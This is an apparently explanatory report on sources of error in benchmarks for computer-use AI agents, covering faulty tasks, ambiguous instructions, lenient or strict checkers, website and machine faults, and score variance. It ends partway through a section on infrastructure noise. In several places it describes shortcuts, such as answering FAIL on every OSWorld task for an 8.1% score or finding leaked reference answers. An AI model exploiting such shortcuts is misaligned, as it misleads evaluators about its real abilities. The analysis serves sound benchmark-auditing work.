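# Sources of error and variance in measuring how well AI agents use computers

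## What does a computer-use agent's success rate measure?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through a screen, a browser or a command line, clicking and typing much as a person would. It consists of a model, which picks each action, and a scaffold, the surrounding program that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and retry rules. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are commercial examples. Developers and customers compare these agents mainly by success rate, the share of a benchmark's tasks that an agent completes.

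Reported success rates have risen quickly. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the leading models of the day on a new benchmark of the same name, and the best completed 12.2% of the tasks. Two years later, *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reported a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on a revised version of that benchmark. Much of the increase reflects better agents, but the test, scaffolds, step limits and machines also changed. To interpret a success rate, readers need to know how it is produced, and a single task can show most of that process.

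### One task from start to score

In its review of OSWorld, the research group Epoch AI quotes a typical instruction: "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." For every task, the OSWorld team wrote an instruction, a configuration file that prepares the computer, and a script that checks the result. Xie and colleagues estimate that each starting state took about one hour to create and each check about two. Two team members who had not written the task then tried to complete it.

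A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. To begin a run, OSWorld starts a virtual machine (a simulated computer, here running the Ubuntu version of Linux) and restores it to a saved snapshot, which erases anything left by an earlier run. It then copies in the task's files and opens them. In the slide task, the agent starts with a presentation already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart to PowerPoint. The team chose half-finished starting points like this because people often ask for help in the middle of a job.

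The scaffold then sends the model the instruction and a screenshot. It may add or substitute an accessibility tree, which is a text listing of the buttons, menus and fields on the screen. The model replies with a line of code such as click(300, 540), the virtual machine carries out the click, the scaffold captures the screen again, and the cycle repeats. In the slide task, the model could select the last two thumbnails in the side panel, choose the duplicate command from a menu, and check the next screenshot for two new slides. The run's trajectory is the full record from the first screenshot to the final state of the machine.

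The loop ends when the model issues DONE for a finished task or FAIL for one it considers impossible, or when the agent runs out of steps. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps in their first experiments. FAIL is the right answer for 30 OSWorld tasks that nobody can carry out, typically because the application lacks the required feature.

After the agent finishes, OSWorld may bring a window to the front and save the open file before scoring the task. It then runs a checker, a program that determines from the state of the machine whether the agent completed the task. For LibreOffice tasks, the checker usually opens the resulting file and either compares it with a reference file or inspects particular settings in it. It returns 1 if the file meets the conditions and 0 if it does not. The formal definition also allows a fraction for partial success, but tasks are normally scored as pass or fail.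 The score does not depend on the steps the agent took, so an agent that opened six wrong menus first gets the same 1 as an agent that went straight to the right one.

The success rate is the average of these scores. If s₁ is the score on the first task, s₂ on the second, and so on up to N tasks, then

success rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N.

OSWorld has 369 tasks, but most evaluators leave out eight that need a Google Drive account. Each of the remaining 361 tasks accounts for 0.28 percentage points of the success rate.

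### The main benchmarks

Other benchmarks follow the same outline and differ in where the tasks run and in how the scoring works.

- OSWorld runs on virtual machines that the evaluator controls. The machines have internet access, though, and by Epoch AI's count about one task in ten relies on live data from the web.
- OSWorld 2.0 has 108 much longer tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours for a skilled person, and even the strongest agent at its release completed only about a fifth of them. It replaces live sites with 31 self-hosted services for email, banking, team chat and the like.
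- WebArena has 812 web tasks, built from 241 templates, on self-hosted sites. Its checkers look at the agent's answer, the page address and the state of the site.
- WorkArena tests office administration on ServiceNow, a commercial workflow platform. It uses remotely hosted ServiceNow instances rather than open public websites, and its checkers inspect the records and fields that the agent was supposed to change.
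- Online-Mind2Web sends agents to live public websites. Human or model judges, who read the trajectory and decide whether the agent succeeded, take the place of a scripted checker.

A self-hosted site stays the same until somebody changes it, which makes tests easier to repeat. A live site is closer to what users face, but its owner can redesign it or block automated visitors at any time. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, ran into both problems. In July 2025 it fixed about 300 reported faults and upgraded the benchmark in place (XLANG Lab, *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). Many people still call the revised version "OSWorld", so two scores under that name may come from different versions of the test.

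### A score as the output of a pipeline

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. They describe a score as the output of a four-stage pipeline, and the slide task passes through all four stages.

The first stage is task construction, where someone sets the wording, the starting state and the reference answer. Suppose the reference file has both copies at the end of the presentation, but the instruction equally allows each copy to sit next to its original. That mismatch exists before any agent starts. This stage can also introduce leaks. If the instruction and the reference file are public, they can end up in a model's training data, or an agent with web access can look them up during a run.

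The second stage, trajectory observation, determines what is kept in the record of a run. Without screenshots, nobody can tell afterwards whether the agent clicked the wrong thumbnail or Impress had frozen. In the third stage, scoring, a checker or judge turns the evidence into a verdict. The fourth stage, reporting, combines hundreds of verdicts into one percentage, in which a bad plan, a missed click, an unavailable website and a faulty checker all count as 0.

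The success rate also depends on the environment and the agent's configuration. The environment is the machine, applications, files and websites in which the agent works. Dong and colleagues discuss stale websites and broken machine images mostly under task construction, but the environment should be treated separately because it can change between two runs of an unchanged task. On configuration, they point out that the same model can look competent under one scaffold and incompetent under another, because the scaffolds give it different actions and different views of the screen.

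Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, put this dependence into a formula. They write a score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c the scaffold and j the scorer. A leaderboard reports S for one fixed scaffold and one fixed scorer, and readers then treat the result as a property of m alone. For computer use the formula needs at least two more letters, t for the version of the task set and e for the environment:

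score = S(m, c, t, e, j).

A change in any of the last four can move the score even if the model stays the same. OSWorld's public leaderboard does not hold c fixed, because developers enter agents with their own scaffolds. Its rankings therefore compare whole systems, and a reader who wants to compare models has to find entries that share a scaffold.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes that errors from several stages multiply. In his example, a pipeline loses 30% of the valid signal when people or models generate the tasks, 20% when it simulates users or surroundings, and 25% at judgment. It keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42 of the signal, compared with the 70% that gets through task generation, the worst single stage. Caban offers this as a rule of thumb, and it supports little more than that, because the percentages are invented, the multiplication assumes that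 the losses are independent, and "valid signal" has no agreed unit. Even so, a careful checker cannot make up for a badly written task.

### Bias, variance and invalidity

A score can be wrong in three ways, each needing a different remedy. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and an agent truly completes 60 of them on average.

Bias is an error in the same direction each time. If an agent completes 60% of tasks and the checker wrongly rejects one in ten of those, the expected score is 54%, which is 6 points too low. Running the benchmark again doesn't remove this bias, because the same checker makes the same mistakes.

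Variance is how much the score changes when the benchmark is repeated. Five full runs might give 51, 57, 54, 52 and 56. Some of this variation comes from the model. Xie and colleagues, for example, ran theirs at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that makes each reply partly random. Slow-loading applications and changing websites add more variation. For a single task that an agent completes with probability p, the variance of a 0-or-1 score is p(1 − p). It is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails.

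The two errors add up in a simple way. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) applies the classical formula to the evaluation of agents:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

In the example, the five scores average 54, so the bias is 6 points and its square is 36. The variance around 54 is 5.2. Together they make 41.2, which is also the average squared distance of the runs from 60. If the evaluator reports the mean of five independent runs instead of a single run, the variance falls to a fifth, about 1.0, but the squared bias is still 36. The typical error falls from 6.4 points to 6.1, with five times as many runs.

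A checker's bias cancels out in a comparison between agents only if it affects them equally. Suppose a second agent also completes 60 tasks, but by less usual methods, and the checker rejects one in five of its solutions. It will average 48 against the first agent's 54, and more runs will make this false gap look more certain.

A score can also be invalid, meaning that it measures something other than what readers think it measures, even if it is exact. Suppose the checker makes no mistakes and the agent passes exactly 60 tasks in every run, but it completes 25 of them by writing Python scripts that edit the files directly, and could not have done those 25 with the mouse. This can happen in OSWorld because the checker examines only the final state. The score of 60 is then correct as a measure of whether the agent can get files into the requested condition by any means, but wrong as a measure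 of whether it can work a graphical interface, for which the figure is 35.

A score's validity thus depends on what someone uses it to claim. Psychologists call this construct validity, which Caban defines as whether an instrument captures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. He warns that raters who all watch the same distorted simulation may agree perfectly and still be measuring the distortion, so consistent scores are evidence only of low variance.

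Zhang and colleagues offer a usable test for one kind of invalidity. The evaluator lists the decisions that the benchmark is supposed to measure, then the decisions that the scaffold leaves to the model. If any decision on the first list is missing from the second, the score does not support a claim about the model's ability. The evaluator can then let the model make those decisions or relabel the score as the performance of the whole system.

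### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of validity, which helps to find where a benchmark goes wrong. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark claims to test. Outcome validity means that a run counts as a success if and only if the agent completed the task.

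When outcome validity breaks, there are two possible errors. For the slide task they look like this:

| | Checker returns 1 | Checker returns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent duplicated the two slides | Correct pass | False fail |
| Agent did not duplicate them | False pass | Correct fail |

A false fail is a run scored as a failure even though the agent completed the task. For example, if the task is to duplicate two slides and the instructions don't say where the copies should go, a checker that accepts copies only at the end of the deck would fail an agent that put each copy beside its original. A false pass is a run scored as a success even though the agent did not complete the task. A checker that only counted slides would pass an agent that had added two blank ones.

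Task validity fails when a task is impossible or when an agent can pass it by a shortcut. If the presentation file is missing from the machine, for example, no agent can duplicate its slides. The score of 0 correctly records that the task wasn't done, but we can't learn anything about the agent from it. Zhu and colleagues also class such results as false negatives. Dong and colleagues separate broken tasks from false fails, which is better because fixing a broken task means repairing the task or machine, while fixing a false fail means improving the checker.

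Shortcuts can instead let an agent pass tasks without any skill with a computer. OSWorld gives full credit for answering FAIL on its 30 impossible tasks, so an agent that gave that answer to every task without looking at the screen would score 30 out of 369, or 8.1%. That is higher than the 5.0% GPT-4o scored in the first round of tests using only screenshots.

False passes and false fails can also cancel out in the success rate. The agent in the earlier example completes 60 tasks out of 100. If the checker rejects 6 of those 60 and accepts 6 of the 40 the agent failed, it will report the correct success rate of 60% despite getting 12 verdicts wrong. A developer who studies the reported failures to improve the agent will then spend time on 6 tasks it completed and overlook 6 it failed.

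## How do faulty or ambiguous tasks distort the score?

Mistakes by the task writers would cause any competent agent to fail some OSWorld tasks, and in a few tasks they give credit to the agent that does worse.

An instruction often has more than one reasonable reading, and the checker accepts only one. When XLANG Lab repaired OSWorld in 2025, it found tasks that required a purple background without specifying which shades counted. In others, the agent had to fill all blank cells, which could mean those in the whole sheet or only in one range.

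Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. One task asks for the "medium price" in a table after filling the gaps with the average. Epoch AI calculated 25.27, but the reference file contains 24.93, so an agent that does the calculation as Epoch did fails every time. In another task, the user wants to know which films on the "IMDB Top 30 list" they haven't seen, and Epoch's reviewers could not work out which list that was.

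XLANG Lab had also marked some tasks as impossible when they weren't. One asked for a custom background in the code editor VS Code, which has no built-in option for this but allows it through an extension. OSWorld rewards the answer FAIL on tasks marked impossible, so an agent that found the extension scored 0, while one that gave up scored 1.

A few instructions never ask for an action. In one, the user complains that Chrome always opens funbrain.com and asks, "What should I do?" An agent that takes the question literally will give advice without changing the browser, and fail. Sometimes the machine lacks what the task needs. Dong and colleagues describe an OSWorld task about the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery.

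### How common are faulty tasks?

Epoch AI reviewed all 361 OSWorld tasks in general use. One author read and classified every task, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. They based their percentages on how often they agreed, and concluded that about 10% of the tasks, or roughly 36, had serious errors. They consider that normal for an AI benchmark.

The 10% includes tasks with wrong reference answers, hopelessly unclear instructions, or checkers that are too strict or too lenient. In one lenient case, the user asks the agent to zoom out "a little" from a spreadsheet displayed at 260%, and the checker accepts any lower zoom level, even an unreadable 10%. Epoch AI does not say how the errors divide among these types. It also does not say how many tasks the second author read, so the estimate rests largely on one person's judgment.

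Dong and colleagues instead re-examined 150 recorded failures and found that 7 (4.7%; 95% confidence interval 2.3% to 9.3%) came from broken tasks, which no agent could complete as shipped. Five of the seven were on AssistantBench, a set of questions about the open web, where failing search engines and CAPTCHAs stopped the agents. The other two were among 57 OSWorld failures. These figures are shares of failures, whereas Epoch's 10% is a share of tasks. Dong and colleagues also count overly strict checkers separately from broken tasks.

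Any such count also depends on how much ambiguity a reviewer will tolerate. Epoch's two authors disagreed about a task with the instruction to "align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right" and similar instructions for slides 4 and 5. One thought it was unclear whether to move the box or align the text inside it, while the other thought "align" more naturally referred to the text. But on two of the slides, several text boxes form a single group, so the agent could align the text in the top box or in every box, or move the top box or the whole group. The first author now considered the task fatally ambiguous. The second guessed that the agent should align only the text in the top box, which is the answer the checker accepts.

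An agent that can carry out all four readings perfectly will pass this task only when it picks the right one. If it chooses correctly half the time, it averages 50% on a task it has the skills to complete, and its results vary from run to run.

People completed 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld study, so Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity should affect no more than 28%. But that figure limits only how often ambiguity made those people fail. More of the tasks could be ambiguous, because a person who guesses the intended reading still passes.

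### What happens when the instructions are clearer?

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, directly measured the effect of ambiguous instructions. They gave GPT-5 each OSWorld instruction with the opening screenshot, the task's configuration and the checker's code, and asked it to add, in a natural tone, only the details that the checker required but the instruction left out. They then ran three agents three times on each task with the original and revised wording.

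| Agent | Single-run success, original | Single-run success, clarified | All three runs succeeded, original | All three runs succeeded, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

GPT-5 gained 10.5 points on a single run, Kimi 4.7 and Claude 2.9. Claude's single-run gain was small enough to be chance, but its gain in tasks solved all three times was statistically significant. Kimi's single-run gain was statistically significant, but its gain in tasks solved all three times was not.

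Clearer wording also changed the gaps between the agents. Claude's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 12.6 points to 5.0, while GPT-5's lead over Kimi grew from 6.8 to 12.6. Unclear instructions therefore lower some agents' scores more than others', and adding the same number of points to every score can't correct for them.

The experiment is good evidence that agents lose points because of unstated requirements. It is weaker evidence of how many points they lose to ambiguity, because a rewrite based on the checker's code can also make the task easier. One original instruction asked the agent to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a table, using Google Scholar. The new version listed the columns, said which citation figures to use, and gave the address of LeCun's profile, and success rose from 0% to 100%. Specifying the citation figures clarifies what the user wants, but giving the address makes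 the task easier, since the agent no longer has to search for the profile and risk meeting a CAPTCHA.

Because of this risk, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared results before and after each rewrite, reviewed the tasks where success changed sharply, and corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand. Five had made the task trivial. In one of those, the agent had to find the discussion with the most replies on the flight-tracking site FlightAware, and GPT-5 had put that discussion's address in the instruction. The other 20 had made the task impossible. For example, GPT-5 misread the name of the checking function and changed a request to brighten a dim picture into a request to darken it. The researchers could easily have missed a smaller hint that raised success from one run in three to two in three.

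Some rewrites also changed the task to fit a faulty checker. One user wanted five addresses of self-service visa machines in Shenzhen, but the checker accepted only documents with exactly three items. After GPT-5 changed the request to three addresses, the agents went from failing every run to passing every run, even though three addresses would not satisfy the original request.

GPT-5 gained the most, perhaps partly because it helped write the instructions. Kimi gained 4.7 points without helping to write or test them, so the benefit isn't limited to a model following its own phrasing.

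A second experiment kept the original instructions and allowed up to five retries after a failure. The agent was either told only that it had failed or given an explanation of what was wrong by a model playing the user. The explanations raised success by a further 8.5 points for GPT-5, 4.2 for Claude and 10.4 for Kimi. Some of them resolved ambiguities in the instructions. For example, when asked to make Times New Roman the default font, GPT-5 changed the default only for the open document, and the simulated user explained that the request covered all future documents.

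Other explanations revealed the checker's requirements. Asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", Claude first turned off screen dimming, which was arguably correct. But the checker tested a different setting, the delay before the computer counts as idle, and the simulated user responded with that setting's internal name and required value. Few real users could do that.

### Should a benchmark test guessing?

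Real users are often vague, and a good assistant should usually be able to work out what they mean. Epoch AI accepts this, and one author there recalls a manager who gave vague formatting instructions and was then upset with the results. The reviewers noticed that people who knew the conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to find a task fatally ambiguous. Some of what looks like guessing is therefore professional knowledge, which a benchmark might reasonably test.

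Epoch objects that interpreting an instruction is a separate skill from operating software. An agent can have all the computer skills OSWorld requires and still fail because it made a reasonable but wrong guess about what an instruction meant. When scores rise, nobody can tell which skill improved.

The objection is stronger for a benchmark that people use to measure computer use. OSWorld is also a poor test of guessing intent, because in the text-box task the agent has to match one author's intention on a question that two careful readers answered differently, and it has no user to ask. At work, a person could settle this with a short question, or the user could correct the result in one sentence.

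*OSWORLD 2.0* separates the two skills better. It removed tasks that were still ambiguous after review. For tasks meant to include missing or conflicting information, it added a simulated user with limited knowledge who can answer the agent's questions. Agents often guessed instead of asking, which is a clearer weakness than picking the wrong reading when no one is there to ask. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that watch for events over long periods, leaves out ambiguity altogether. It replaced unclear messages in a task about reporting payment failures.

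*EA-Bench* (2026) has 63 work tasks with full instructions and 169 variants in which information is deliberately missing, redundant or contradictory. Comparing an agent's results on the two versions of a task shows how much the imperfect instructions lowered the agent's score. But good variants are hard to make. The developers kept only 232 of 792 candidates, including the 63 full versions.

Evaluators who keep a single version of each task need a rule for deciding which unstated requirements are fair. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) offers a rubric based on the fact that the agent cannot see the tests. Under this rubric, a failure is the agent's error if it overlooked a standard technique that the instruction could reasonably assume. A gap in the instruction is less serious if the agent could have filled it with ordinary tools. By that standard,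 an OSWorld agent should work out the column order of a spreadsheet, because it can open the file, but it can't be expected to know that a car-rental task requires pickup and return at noon when the user gave only the dates.

The evaluator could repair the car-rental task by adding the time to the instruction or by letting the checker accept any time. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, has two defect labels for this kind of mismatch: instructions that omit what the tests require, and tests that reject work the instructions allow. XLANG Lab mostly changed OSWorld's checkers rather than its instructions, to keep new scores comparable with old ones. Changing the checkers also preserves the vague wording of real requests without penalizing agents for a reasonable reading.

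### The ceiling on the score

If a share b of the tasks cannot be passed, no agent can score above 1 − b. For an agent with success rate s, those tasks make up this share of its failures:

share of failures = b / (1 − s).

Suppose that the 10% of tasks Epoch found faulty are all impossible to pass. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the revised OSWorld, so these tasks would account for about 36 of its roughly 60 failures, or 61% (0.10 / 0.165). Its success rate on the other tasks would be about 93% (0.835 / 0.90). For an agent scoring 12.2%, the best result when OSWorld first appeared, the same 36 tasks would account for only 11% of failures. As agents improve, their remaining failures therefore reveal less about them, and more runs won't remove this bias.

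The 61% is an upper bound because it assumes that every faulty task is impossible to pass. Epoch's 10% figure for faulty tasks includes some with lenient checkers, which raise the score by letting agents pass too easily. An agent can also pass an ambiguous task by guessing the intended reading. If only half of the faulty tasks are impossible to pass, that half makes up 30% of Claude Opus 4.8's failures.

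Later results suggest that the true share is lower. The *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, the company Yutori's copy of the official results from August 2026, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and a system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2%. If 36 tasks were impossible to pass, the second system would have had to pass every other task in the benchmark. More likely, some of the 36 can be passed, or XLANG Lab had repaired some of them by then. The lab has kept editing tasks, and Epoch AI found that about 10% of the instructions had changed since the July 2025 overhaul.

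The sample from Dong and colleagues also suggests that fewer than 10% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible to pass. If 10% were, they would account for at least 10% of any agent's failures, or about 6 of the 57 that the researchers examined. They found 2 failures on such tasks, but with a sample this small, the difference could be luck.

### Rewording and removing web tasks

WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, shows what can happen when evaluators deal with faulty tasks on their own. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, had two annotators independently read every task. They then produced a revised benchmark of 535 tasks with more exact wording:

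| Original task | Problem | Revised task |
|---|---|---|
| Find a vegetarian lasagna recipe | The agent may leave the site where it started | Find it on Allrecipes |
| "Book" a hotel near the Louvre | The user only wants to find one | "Find" a hotel on Booking.com |
| Find a hotel in Bali for January 1 to 4, 2024 | The dates have passed | Use dates a fixed number of days ahead |
| Find locksmiths "open now" in Texas City | The answer depends on the time of the run | Find locksmiths open at 10:00 a.m. |

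More than 75 of the original tasks, about 12%, contain fixed dates. Many become impossible once those dates pass, so evaluators move the dates forward, often without saying by how much. The size of the shift affects difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach a distant date.

The annotators also found that about 15% of tasks ask for facts that a model may already know or can find with one search, such as the men's 100-meter world record. An agent can pass these tasks with almost no skill at using websites, so removing only the impossible tasks would leave the score too high.

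Developers have handled the impossible tasks in different ways, so, as with OSWorld, one name now covers several different tests. Browser Use, which makes a web agent also called Browser Use, removed 55 tasks as impossible and reported 89% on the remaining 588. Akkil and colleagues consider many of the 55 difficult but possible. If the agent had failed all 55, its score on the full benchmark would have been about 81%. Skyvern, another developer, removed eight tasks and made others easier, for example by accepting a cookie recipe with 4.5 stars instead of five.

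On the revised benchmark, OpenAI's Operator agent completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Clearer wording can't explain the whole 18.4-point difference. Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks with harder ones, failed agents that finished on the wrong website, and used their own human judges. The live sites may also have changed between the two tests. To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers would need to run Operator on the old and new versions of the same tasks at the same time, with the same judges. Several of them work for Emergence AI, which has its own web agent.

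## How do machines, websites and timing change the result?

A well-written task can still fail if the computer or website doesn't work as the task's author expected. XLANG Lab found that OSWorld scores depended on the speed of the evaluator's computer, even though OSWorld runs on virtual machines, which should make its tests almost exactly repeatable. The lab's 2025 repairs dealt with many such faults, both in the websites that agents visited and in the machines themselves.

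### Faults on websites

Google and several shopping sites showed OSWorld's agents CAPTCHAs, which are meant to keep automated visitors out. Other sites, such as NBA.com, blocked connections from certain regions. The same agent could therefore pass a task on one network and fail it on another. Budget, a car-rental company, added CAPTCHAs to its site, so an agent's score could also drop from one month to the next.

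XLANG Lab sent traffic for heavily protected sites through proxies, which hide the machine's own internet address. It moved other tasks to similar sites, for example from the ticket seller SeatGeek to Ticketek. Moving a task keeps it possible, but its old and new scores then come from different websites.

A website redesign can break either the task or its checker. Speedtest.net removed the option to export results as a CSV file, so agents could no longer do a task that relied on it. In other cases the agent could still do the task, but the checker returned a score of 0 because it looked for page elements that the site had renamed or moved. XLANG Lab changed some of these checkers to examine the page's address instead. Addresses also change, as happened with Apple's product-comparison page, so the lab added a checker that accepts approximate matches.

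Booking tasks fail when nothing is available on the requested dates. XLANG Lab extended some booking periods from four months to eight or more and replaced places that agents could no longer reserve.

### Faults on the machine

One OSWorld task asks the agent to copy a screenshot to the cursor's position in a LibreOffice Writer document. Before the agent starts, a setup script opens the document and presses the down key eight times to move the cursor to the ninth line. The script didn't reliably wait for Writer to finish loading, so on a slow machine the keystrokes could arrive too early and leave the cursor on the first line. An agent that then pasted the screenshot at the cursor, as asked, would put it in the wrong place. XLANG Lab fixed this by making the setup wait until the file was open.

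A new machine on Amazon's cloud service can start before its whole disk has arrived, and it fetches the missing parts when a program first needs them. This made LibreOffice take a minute to open on first launch. An agent that takes a step every three seconds would use 20 steps during that wait, more than the 15 agents had in the first OSWorld experiments. XLANG Lab cut the disk image from 50 to 25 gigabytes and adjusted the pauses between actions for different machine sizes.

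Slow loading affects some agents more than others. A model that takes a minute to reply may never see a half-loaded window, while a faster model may try to click a button that hasn't appeared yet.

Missing fonts can also lower an agent's score. When LibreOffice can't find a font, it substitutes another, which may change the layout of a slide or page. A checker that compares the result with a reference file can then reject correct work. File storage caused failures too. OSWorld kept its starting files and reference answers on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked all downloads when too many people ran the benchmark. XLANG Lab installed the missing fonts and moved the files to Hugging Face.

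### What earlier tasks leave behind

OSWorld restores its virtual machine before each run, but WebArena's tasks normally share one copy of each website. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) explains that if an agent submits a code change on WebArena's GitLab site, the change will still be there during later tasks. If a later task asks how many changes are waiting for review, the correct answer would then differ from the checker's stored answer. Leftover changes can also raise a score, because the checker may pass an agent that does nothing if an earlier agent has already made the change that the task asks for.

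The remedy in *WebArena* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, is to reset the site by deleting its container (a package holding the site, its software and its data) and starting a new one from the original image. This takes between a few seconds and a minute per site, and the developers expected it to add little to the total time. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) reports a larger effect on VisualWebArena, a 910-task extension of WebArena with tasks that involve images. A full run took 68 hours without resets and more than 90 hours with them, about a third longer.

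Evaluators can save time by running tasks in parallel, but two agents working on the same site can change each other's pages mid-task. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) presents software that runs several web benchmarks through one interface. For WebArena, the software resets the sites between agents and follows a list of which tasks must wait for others. These dependencies limit WebArena to two to four tasks at once, while a laptop can run up to 20 tasks at once if they don't interfere.

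The French firm H Company ran into the same limits when it tested its agent Surfer 2. In *Surfer 2*, Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) report that state left over from previous runs could affect WebArena results, and that large-scale parallel runs were impractical. This makes it hard to repeat the benchmark often enough to get a precise score.

A better solution is to give each task its own copy of the site. *Let's Think in Two Steps* rebuilt VisualWebArena to run separate copies in parallel and reset them by default, which cut a full run to about 12 hours. *WEBSERV* (2025) also isolates tasks that change a site, and the models it tested scored higher than on ordinary WebArena. But WEBSERV also gives models a different view of the page and different actions, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of changes left by earlier tasks. An evaluator could measure that effect by running one agent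 through the same tasks in several orders, with and without resets. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for testing agents, requires a reset function because results can depend on task order without one.

### Broken connections and redesigned sites

Researchers can measure how much a fault matters by introducing it on purpose and keeping everything else the same. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) did this with a proxy that replaced normal web pages with failures. For a network error, the proxy waited 10 seconds and then showed an error page. For a server error, it returned code 500, a general failure message. A person would usually refresh the page in both cases.

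Researchers tested GPT-4o on 660 WebArena tasks, all 643 WebVoyager tasks, and the 112 tasks in REAL, which uses replicas of sites such as Amazon and Uber. Each benchmark had its own scaffold. They then repeated the tests with an added instruction to refresh the page after an error.

| Success rate | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
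| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41% |

Network errors lowered scores by 8.7 points on WebArena, 12.5 on REAL and 40 on WebVoyager. Server errors lowered them by 7.1, 9.9 and 12 points, respectively. On WebArena, the agent often gave up when it met network errors, averaging 3.2 steps per task, down from 12.6. WebVoyager's scaffold sends the agent to Google when a page fails, which helped after server errors but was little use when the connection itself seemed broken.

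A third fault, slow-loading JavaScript (the code that makes buttons and menus work), barely changed the score on WebVoyager, where the agent did worse only when delays exceeded 30 seconds. The agents on the other two benchmarks, which used different software to control the browser, did notably worse with delays above five seconds.

These drops don't show how much ordinary connection problems lower performance, because that depends on how often the problems occur. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current agents may recover better. Recovery is partly a skill that models can learn. In the 2026 version of the study, Kara and colleagues trained a small model on examples of agents recovering from failures, and its recovery rate rose by 88.9% in relative terms. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent will perform on the real web should therefore keep some faults in the test and make them the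 same for every agent.

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) similarly tested redesigns, using an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions modeled on different periods of web design. The 231 task goals and the underlying data stayed the same. People completed 97.1% of the tasks on every version, so the older designs didn't make the tasks harder for them.

The table shows two small open models, Qwen-3 VL 8B and Gemma-3 12B. They received either the page's HTML or a screenshot with numbered labels on clickable items.

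| Success rate by site version | 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (modern) | 6 (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HTML | 27.8% | 23.3% | 22.6% | 24.6% | 20.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen, labeled screenshots | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Gemma, labeled screenshots | 7.4% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% |

Qwen's score varied by 18.8 points with labeled screenshots and by 7.4 points with HTML. Which model did better also depended on the site version, with Gemma leading on the three oldest designs and Qwen on the other three. A benchmark with only one version of each site would have given a clear ranking that another version would have reversed.

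Training can make this sensitivity worse. After Ishmam and Marino trained another small model on the oldest version, it scored 23.0% on that version, but its score fell with each later design, to 9.7% on the fifth. The six versions differ much more than a typical website changes in a year, so scores on a live benchmark should usually drift less than this between two tests.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

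Even harmless changes to the desktop can affect results. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made two altered versions of OSWorld's Ubuntu desktop, with different cursor sizes, icons, dock positions and time zones. One also had new wallpaper. They ran each agent three times on the normal desktop, then replaced the second and third runs with one run on each altered desktop.

| Agent | Single-run success, normal | Single-run success, altered | All three runs succeeded, normal | All three runs succeeded, altered |
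|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 67.5% | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 56.1% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 51.6% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Only Claude's decline was statistically significant. The 2.7-point drop in its single-run figure understates the effect, because one of the three runs in the "altered" column used the normal desktop. The two runs on altered desktops averaged about 4 points (2.7 × 3/2) below the two they replaced. Kimi barely changed, possibly because its results already varied so much on the normal desktop.

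The time zone change is arguably more than cosmetic, though the researchers describe all the changes that way. Changing a computer's time zone from Los Angeles to Tokyo can change today's date, and with it the right answer to a task about "next Monday". Testing each change separately would show whether Claude had trouble with the desktop's appearance or with the time zone.

### Memory and processor limits

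The best measurement of how hardware affects scores comes from coding agents, which work mostly through a command line. In 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that infrastructure errors stopped up to 6% of tasks.

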